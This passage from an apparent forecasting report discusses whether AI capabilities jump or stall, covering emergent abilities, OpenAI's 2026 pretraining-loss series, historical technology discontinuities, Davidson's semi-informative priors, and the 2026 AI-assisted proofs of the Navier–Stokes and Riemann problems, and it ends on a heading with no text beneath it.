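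Wei and colleagues recognised that strict scoring might partly explain why abilities appear suddenly. They also found that models' loss on some tasks had been falling while their scores were still flat.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) took the argument further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, they also found that small models sometimes got an answer exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only for choosing the right option. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly.

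Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in scores needn't reflect a sudden change inside the model. But strict scoring is sometimes the right way to measure an ability, because it is closer to what users care about. A program with one wrong character may not run, and an accountant can't use a five-digit total with one wrong digit. Partial credit is still useful to forecasters because it helps them see progress early.

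Later work also found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, they did no better than chance until loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

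In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found another cause, random variation between training runs. They trained small models many times on tasks such as addition, changing only the random starting conditions. At some sizes, only a few runs learned a method that worked on longer problems. The chance of success rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump at a size that depended partly on luck. Companies face the same problem because they usually do only one full-scale training run for a model.

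Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because a model picks the right answer only if it gives that answer a higher probability than every wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30%, it passes when the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but fails when they get 50%, 15% and 5%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Researchers have had mixed success predicting such scores from small training runs. In one attempt, predictions for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters came within two percentage points on four tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

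Research up to 2026 indicates that strict scoring explains many of the jumps in the original dispute, but that some abilities do appear late in training or only above a certain size. Loss remains much easier to predict than performance on any single task.

### When a tool becomes worth using

People adopt a tool when it beats what they already have, so its use can jump even if its quality improves slowly. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes for a task and 30 minutes to check an AI system's attempt. If the attempt fails, she does the task herself. With success rate p, using AI takes her 30 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than 60 only if p is above 50%.

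At 45% success she has no reason to use the system. At 55% she should use it for every such task, though it saves her only three minutes each time. The number of users would therefore change suddenly even though the time saved changes little. The threshold also depends on how long it takes to check an attempt. If she could check one in ten minutes, the system would be worth using from 17% success, so a better testing tool could cause the same jump with no improvement in the model.

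People across an economy do different tasks and need different amounts of effort to check the results, so total use should grow more smoothly than any one person's. It can still rise quickly if many people face similar thresholds, as programmers do.

A high test score doesn't guarantee that a system has reached this point. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. In an online discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Another replied that its impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard text collection. Its impact depended on what people could do with it, and they couldn't tell that from the perplexity score.

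### Criticality

With chains, strict scoring and usefulness, the underlying trend stays the same after the threshold, but in a nuclear chain reaction the process itself changes. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it.

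On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium. They raised k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one, to about 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled roughly every two minutes. After 10,000 generations, or about 17 minutes, a reaction with k = 1.0006 is 400 times as strong as at the start, while one with k = 0.9994 has shrunk to a four-hundredth of its starting strength.

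The physicists expected the crossing. Below the threshold, the pile multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by a total of 1/(1 − k), so the readings rise steeply as k approaches 1. They measured this rise as they added layers, so they could work out in advance which layer would make the pile critical.

The loop in which AI systems improve AI research follows the same formula, with the loop's strength in place of k. Fermi could measure k to within a small fraction of a percent, but estimates of the loop's strength in 2026 range from about 10% to just under 60% of the threshold. A forecaster therefore knows where the threshold is but not how close AI research is to it.

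### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which shows their gradual improvement. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits tied to this measure. Kahn (2026) describes this as a possible way to coordinate a slowdown in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. According to Hindustan Times, the loss is measured on a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training.

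The table gives the values stated in OpenAI's text and those for a Microsoft model tested on the same data. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−loss) is the probability that a model typically assigns to the next piece of code.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
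| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | – |
| Recent OpenAI models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Range that OpenAI expects to reach | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, fell much further with GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an internal model. Many of the claims that AI had hit a wall date from the period when the loss was nearly flat.

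OpenAI's models nevertheless became much more capable during that time. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, released in September 2024, an ECI score of 136.6 and GPT-5, released 11 months later, a 150. OpenAI got most of this improvement from teaching models to reason after pretraining, which doesn't reduce the loss, so a forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed it.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

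That comparison makes the recent change look more exceptional than it was, because the long flat stretch after GPT-4 pulls down the average rate for the whole period before 2026. Nearly all the earlier improvement came between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, when the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year. The recent decline was roughly twice as fast as that.

The steep decline may also have come from OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the turning point as the product of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to have proved this account, but the account fits OpenAI's statement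 that the acceleration came mostly from long-term research and compute, and only in small part from automation.

If gw is right, the steep decline could end once OpenAI has used up its backlog. But OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, so AI's help with design may be replacing the backlog as a source of progress.

### How far to trust the series

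Some of the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, a concern thezvi attributes to Ord. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve but accepts that it could, and says OpenAI has acknowledged using only a small amount of test data. A small sample makes the absolute values uncertain, but the differences between models should be more reliable because every model had to predict the same code.

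A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have made the curve look too flat. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures might not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 920. If a model predicts the file equally well with either, its total loss stays the same, but its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.99. That rise would hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain the steep decline in 2026.

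Different tokenizers also make it hard to compare loss across companies. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies might need to report loss per byte of text instead, which depends less on how a tokenizer divides the text.

Another problem is that the test uses code, which OpenAI warns is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Newer models may have trained on more code like OpenAI's, even if they never saw the test files. If so, they would improve more on this test than on other material. The results would be more informative if OpenAI also published losses on general text.

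OpenAI also doesn't know how low the loss can go. Some of the code is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 58% of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.65, but only 16% if it were zero. Near the minimum, the loss has to fall more slowly, while each small gain may mean a larger improvement in ability. Someone who saw only the loss could mistake this for a stall.

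According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts text perfectly would also predict the mistakes people make in it. Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also declines over time. He considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

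### Whether lower loss caused the new abilities

Pachocki argues that the new abilities came mainly from better prediction. thezvi questions this because many things improved at the same time. Between GPT-4 and the model that began to solve open mathematics problems, OpenAI also gained more compute and better methods of training models to reason, so better prediction alone may not explain the results.

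A gradual fall in loss could still make reasoning training start to work on problems that had been out of reach. This training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose solving a problem depends on producing the right 30 tokens, and the model's loss on them falls by 0.15 per token, as loss on OpenAI's code did between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model. The chance of getting all 30 right then rises by a factor of e^4.5, or about 90. A success that used to take 10,000 attempts would take about 110, often enough for training to reinforce it.

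This calculation shows how the two might be connected, but it isn't evidence that they were. A better test would be to apply the same reasoning training to several base models with different losses and see whether they gained the same abilities. MAI-2 Base is also a useful comparison because its loss is close to that of OpenAI's base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models' abilities differed greatly after similar further training, loss would explain less than Pachocki believes.

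Pachocki thinks AI research could see a jump like the one in mathematics, with many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This is plausible because deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. But testing new training methods takes compute, so a sudden supply of good ideas would speed up AI research less than it speeds up mathematics.

### Jumps in past technologies

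The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends in the history of technology, including bridge spans, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives (Katja Grace, *Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020). It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten jumps that were clearly more than 100 years, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

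Four of the ten cases involved crossing the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919, and the first intercontinental missile in 1958. Cables, aircraft and rockets had been gaining range for years, but each shortened the crossing time only once it could reach the other side. Chains of steps and usefulness produce threshold effects of this kind.

Another four were unusually large or ambitious projects: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge. The bridge's main span was almost twice as long as any before it. The Great Eastern failed commercially as a passenger ship, so its jump in size did not bring a matching jump in usefulness.

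The other two depended on new physics. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. In 1987 physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at about 93 degrees above absolute zero, far above earlier records. It was the first such material they could cool with liquid nitrogen instead of expensive liquid helium.

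About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Grace treats this figure as an upper bound for technology in general because AI Impacts chose many of the trends for their apparent jumps. Even in this sample, large jumps were rare, at about one per trend every thousand years. In the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

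OpenAI's loss doesn't meet that standard either. The 0.15 fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76 equals about seven years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, and it took several models. The mathematical abilities that appeared near the end of this decline could still qualify as a jump, depending on how one measures them. The historical record therefore gives forecasters more reason to expect smooth progress in the underlying measure than in what people can do with the models.

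### What a forecaster can predict

A model's loss, which improves smoothly, can often be predicted well in advance. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, but said that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

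Such a prediction assumes that the developer knows which methods and how much compute it will use. Forecasts several years ahead are less certain because those may change, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. At the recent rate of decline, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to the 0.70 to 0.68 range in five to six months. If the recent steep decline was a catch-up, the average rate since GPT-4 is a better guide. That rate was about 0.043 a year from March 2023 to autumn 2026, and at that pace the same range would be 17 to 22 months away.

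Neither calculation predicts what a model will be able to do when it gets there. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities to expect and that OpenAI may not even be testing for them. He also says that nobody could have known beforehand at which losses the existing abilities would appear.

Forecasters can make better predictions about a job they understand in detail. If they know that it has about 100 steps and that errors are hard to repair, they can estimate the reliability it requires and when models might reach it. They can also test a model many times and count rare successes. At 95% reliability per step, a system completes a 100-step job in about six of every 1,000 attempts. Ten attempts would probably all fail, while 1,000 would include a few successes.

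## Estimating the chance of a long stall

Forecasters can see a threshold coming when a system succeeds occasionally before it succeeds reliably. They usually have no such warning when a problem needs a new idea, because every attempt before the right one may fail completely. They therefore have to estimate the chance of a stall from how long hard problems have lasted elsewhere and how fast effort is growing. This evidence supports a probability of about 10% that a stall of at least five years will start by the end of 2030, though 5% and 20% are both defensible.

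### Why more effort might not help

A company can estimate when it will finish work whose steps it knows, such as ordering twice as many chips and finding a site for them. It can't estimate when it will find an idea that nobody has had, because it doesn't know which experiments to run or whom to hire.

Extra attempts help less than they seem to if they all rest on the same mistake. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But if there is also a 70% chance that the whole field shares a false assumption that makes every attempt fail, the chance of at least one success falls to 19%, and even unlimited attempts can't raise it above 30%. Fast-growing fields are prone to this because newcomers learn the methods their employers already use. AI systems that do research could make it worse, since ten thousand copies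 of one model probably have similar ideas.

A problem may also need several breakthroughs. Suppose it needs three, and researchers have a 10% chance of finding each one in any year. If they recognise each breakthrough when it comes, they need about 18 years on average, compared with 10 for a single breakthrough. But if each one is useless without the other two, nobody will know to keep it. All three then have to come in the same year, and the chance of that is one in a thousand in any given year.

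AI could plausibly hit such a wall. Further progress might depend on models that keep learning from a few examples on the job, and that might require a new design, a new training method and new hardware all at once. Any laboratory that tried only one of the three would get worse results than with current methods and drop it. Spending could then rise tenfold without bringing anyone closer to building such models.

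### Stalls in AI, speech recognition and fusion

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, which have a single layer of adjustable connections, can't learn some simple rules. Researchers needed a way to train networks with several layers. Paul Werbos described one in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people took it up until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a version in 1986. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill argued that other AI methods worked on toy problems but failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Funders in Britain and the United States then cut their support, so effort fell during much of this stall.

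The stall of the late 1980s followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Companies had invested heavily in them, and governments paid for related research through Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. But expert systems couldn't handle cases their rules left out, and large collections of rules became hard to maintain. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed. This stall is better evidence for a brick wall than the one in the 1970s, because effort was still rising when the trouble began.

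In a 2010 essay, *Rest in Peas*, Robert Fortner argued that the accuracy of speech recognition had stopped improving in 2001, well short of human level. His claim was too strong for some tests, but most systems still relied on statistical methods from the 1980s. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu cut the word error rate on recorded telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016 Microsoft was reporting error rates on a similar test about as low as those of professional transcribers. Speech researchers had tried small neural networks since the late 1980s, but by 2011 they had far more recordings, and graphics chips fast enough to train large networks, so growth in compute helped end the stall.

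Fusion power has taken longest. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the target (2.05 megajoules). The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so this was still far from a working power station. Fusion isn't a stall in the strict sense, though, because physicists greatly improved the performance of their reactors between the 1960s and the 1990s, and the United States cut its fusion budget by more than half in real terms after the late 1970s.

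None of these fields tripled its effort every year for a decade and still made no progress. Their histories are good evidence that experts can be wrong by decades about when a problem will be solved, but weak evidence about how long a stall would last if effort kept growing as fast as it has in AI.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has many more cases, with clear dates. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by AI Impacts, records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and when, if ever, they were settled. The times to resolution roughly fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, so about half of the conjectures were still open a century after they were proposed.

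An exponential curve has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance that someone solves a problem in the next period, given that nobody has solved it yet. Here the rate is about 0.7% a year, or 7% a decade. The rate for ordinary problems must be higher, because a conjecture that someone proves within a year rarely becomes famous, so a list drawn from Wikipedia consists mostly of hard problems.

The hazard rate stayed constant while the number of mathematicians grew, which is odd. Perhaps the chance of a solution depends on the percentage by which total effort grows. If total effort grew by 4% a year, it doubled about every 18 years, so a half-life of 100 years spanned 5.7 doublings. Each doubling had an 11.5% chance of bringing a solution. In a field that tripled its total effort every year, 5.7 doublings would take 3.6 years instead of 100.

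These data also fit another explanation, that hard conjectures have to wait for the rest of mathematics to develop. In that case, extra effort on them would achieve little and the half-life would stay near a century.

### Effort and elapsed time

Suppose an obstacle is overcome once the cumulative effort in a field reaches ten times today's total. If cumulative effort triples every year, this takes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. If annual effort has always been constant and remains so, it takes nine times the field's age, or about 630 years for a field as old as AI.

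The table extends the calculation to larger obstacles. The second row assumes that yearly effort grows 9.5-fold by 2030, as projected earlier, and then stays level.

| Path of effort | Years to reach 10 times today's total | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Slows until 2030, then stays level | 3 | 17 | 160 |
| Tripled every year until now, then stays level | 8 | 90 | 910 |
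| Grows 4% a year | 59 | 117 | 176 |
| Always level, in a 70-year-old field | 630 | 6,930 | 69,930 |

With slower growth, a tenfold obstacle takes three years to overcome instead of two, but a hundredfold obstacle takes 17 years instead of four. A shortage of chips, power or money could therefore prolong a stall by more than a decade. Duplicated work also makes stalls longer. With λ = 0.5 in the Jones equation, the tenfold obstacle takes 4.2 years even if effort triples every year.

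If overcoming an obstacle requires long tests, growth doesn't make each test shorter. To find out whether an AI system can run a business well for a year, researchers have to let it run one for a year. Five such tests, each designed from the results of the one before, would take five years. More chips would let researchers test more systems in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still take a year.

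Few obstacles in AI research so far have required long waits, because most experiments take days or months. Waiting alone would cause a ten-year stall only if researchers had to do about 40 three-month training runs one after another. But as AI systems take on longer jobs, testing whether they do those jobs well will take longer too.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In practice nobody knows how large an obstacle is. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed a way to estimate the probability of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) without knowing this. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated past research as a series of trials that could have produced AGI but didn't, and asked how likely the next trials were to succeed.

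Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from past successes and failures. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Researchers usually date AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 they had failed to build AGI for 64 years. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejected this because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year.

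His version replaces that 50% with a more plausible first-trial chance, f. In its simplest form, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(n + 1/f)

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(n + m + 1/f − 1)

With f = 1/300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16/379, or about 4%.

The same formula can describe a stall. If researchers have a 10% chance of overcoming an obstacle in the first year, then after 20 failed years their chance in the next year is 1/30, or 3.3%. They would need another 29 years to have even odds of success. The chance falls because each failed year makes it more likely that the problem is a hard one. Unlike AI Impacts' constant hazard rate, the formula implies that stalls that have already lasted a long time tend to last much longer.

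Davidson also defined trials as percentage increases in researcher-years or in the compute used for the largest systems, instead of as calendar years. He chose percentages over fixed amounts because he was uncertain even about the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take. If a trial is a 1% rise in total effort, growth of 4% a year gives ln 1.04 / ln 1.01, or about 4 trials a year. Doubling every year gives about 70 trials a year, and tripling gives about 110.

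This choice changes the forecast considerably. The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns correspond to yearly first-trial chances of 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100.

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
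| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate was 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. It combines the different kinds of trial and starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

The 8% estimate is now out of date, even by Davidson's own method. He assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036, which gives about 168 trials in 16 years. A field that triples its total effort every year completes 168 trials in 18 months. He also left out what AI systems could already do, because he wanted a starting estimate that forecasters could adjust for such evidence.

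### Whether the first-trial chance is arbitrary

Nobody can measure f, yet it affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation. With calendar years as trials, increasing f from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1% to 9%. Davidson accepts that his inputs are highly subjective and that other people would get different results.

Davidson replies that comparisons with other technologies still narrow the range. He considered how often ambitious projects have succeeded when a serious scientific field was trying to build something feasible, and how often new technologies have transformed work, so he thinks it would be hard to justify an f below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. People who reject the method also need some value of f, whether or not they state it. Within this framework, he argues, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must think that a sensible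 observer in 1956 would have expected it to take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures since 1956 can't justify such a low figure, because they barely change the estimate.

The reply shows that f isn't completely arbitrary, but it leaves a wide range of possible values. The choice of f stops mattering only when the number of failures is much larger than 1/f. After 3,000 failed trials, the next trial has a 1 in 3,100 chance of success if f is 1/100, and a 1 in 4,000 chance if f is 1/1,000. A new obstacle in AI would have no failed trials yet, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on f. The method is more reliable for comparing rates of growth than for estimating the probability itself.

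Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, either in any order or one after another. These models gave similar results for 2036 but much lower chances of AGI in the first decades of research. Work on a new obstacle would be in its first years, so if overcoming it took several breakthroughs, the stall would last longer than the simple formula suggests.

### The mathematics results of 2026

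In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2026. That autumn, AI systems produced proofs for two more.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can when a smooth outside force drives the flow. OpenAI says the proof settles statements C and D in the Clay Institute's formulation, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*.

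OpenAI ran up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours, using millions of dollars of compute, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). That is at most 880,000 hours of agent time, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but the comparison shows how much work AI can do in a few days. OpenAI had the model try all six remaining Millennium Prize problems and announced a solution to only one.

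OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests every step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. In late November, outside mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not yet fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

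It is also unclear how much the system achieved by itself. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It accepts, however, that its models may have benefited from records of how the two mathematicians used its tools, with identifying details removed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the problem solved but notes the controversy.

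The other proof is of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and states where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper.

This proof has had much more outside checking. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the code was correct. They also checked the statement being proved, because a flawless Lean proof could still prove the wrong one. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times'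 *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

On 25 November a team at Anthropic published a proof of both versions in about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking programs on it and found no errors, and that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got favourable results in his own checks. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original code, and that the rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that Mathlib lacked.

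Human understanding of the proof lags far behind these checks. When the short version appeared, no mathematician had read it through, and Rubinstein's 265-page explanation was still incomplete. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards a prize. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that the institute hadn't decided whether an AI-assisted proof qualifies. For forecasting purposes, the hypothesis is proved, and the open questions are who deserves credit and what the proof means.

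The remaining claims deserve less weight. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September, but the total doesn't separate proofs that outsiders have checked from those they haven't. One of these problems is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof OpenAI announced on 6 October and other mathematicians have since examined. thezvi also lists a proof by Anthropic that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. This proof is best treated as the company's claim until outsiders confirm it.

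### Why so many fell at once

Two Millennium problems were solved within three months of each other. If each of the six open problems had followed AI Impacts' half-life of 100 years, the chance of two or more being solved in the same three months would have been about 1 in 22,000. The old hazard rate clearly no longer applied. The problems come from different branches of mathematics, so the most likely explanation is the new tool that people applied to all of them.

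Some of the problems may have needed a new combination of known ideas. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but hadn't put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. But according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that argument uses calculus in a way that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that step with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

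The 167 years also make the Riemann hypothesis look more resistant to effort than it was. According to Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, most serious mathematicians never tried to prove it. Many worked on easier related problems instead, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) describes. A famous unsolved problem can put people off because they might spend a career on it and have nothing to show for it. The hypothesis was therefore never a good example of a wall that withstood growing effort. A field can also keep advancing while its best-known problem is stuck, because researchers move to questions they can answer.

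When progress came, it was very fast. Howlett reports that in August 2026 Claude raised the share of the function's important zeros known to be in the right place from 41.6% to 67.2%. In Alpöge's timeline, just under six weeks passed between OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and a proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July, and around 2035 shortly before it appeared. It also quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050".

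People working without AI may also have been getting closer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost 12 years, using a different approach. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Masullo says the paper isn't fit for submission. If he can complete it, AI will have brought the proof forward by perhaps a few years rather than decades.

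### What carries over to AI research

These results weaken the claim that extra attempts only repeat the same failures. They came from systems that could try many approaches and have a computer check each one, and some problems in AI research can be checked this way too. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argues that the methods should make AI good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself.

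Ideas in AI research are slower to test than proofs in mathematics, and the results are less certain. Lean can check a proof without new data, and OpenAI took 17 hours to formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes proof. Testing a new way to train models may take weeks on thousands of chips, and the result may not hold for larger models. The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence against a long stall on any missing idea that researchers can test in small training runs, but much weaker evidence about ideas that work only at full scale or in combination with other ideas. Four of the Millennium problems also remain open, and OpenAI's system had tried and failed to solve at least one of them, P versus NP.

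### A rough probability

AI progress will stall by the end of 2030 only if it runs into an obstacle that blocks nearly every route forward and if that obstacle lasts.

AI as a whole has entered two long stalls in about 70 years, one in the 1970s and one in the late 1980s. That rate implies a 2.9% chance of entering one in any given year, or 11% over the four years from 2027 to 2030.

How long an obstacle lasts depends on how effort grows. On the slowing path, total effort grows about 22-fold in five years, or 4.5 doublings. If each doubling has the 11.5% chance of success derived from the conjectures, the obstacle has a 58% chance of lasting all five years. Davidson's central f of 1/300 a year, spread over the four trials in a year of 4% growth, is about 1/1,200 per trial, which raises that chance to 79%. If overcoming the obstacle depends on elapsed time instead of effort, the conjectures'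 hazard rate of 0.7% a year gives 97%. Multiplying these figures by 11% gives a 6% to 11% chance of a long stall.

The weakest number is the count of two stalls. Two stalls in 70 years is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.35% to 10% a year, which would put the final estimate between about 1% and 33%. The two stalls may also be a poor guide to the present, because funding fell during both, which made them longer.

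Leading laboratories all rely on similar methods, so one missing idea could hold up all of them. But when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved, training models to reason gave another way to improve them. Testable ideas should also be easier to find now that AI systems can search for them. These considerations roughly cancel out, so the estimate stays near 10%. It should rise if growth in compute slows sooner than projected, and fall if AI systems begin to find training methods that still work in the largest models.

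## Checking past claims that AI had hit a wall

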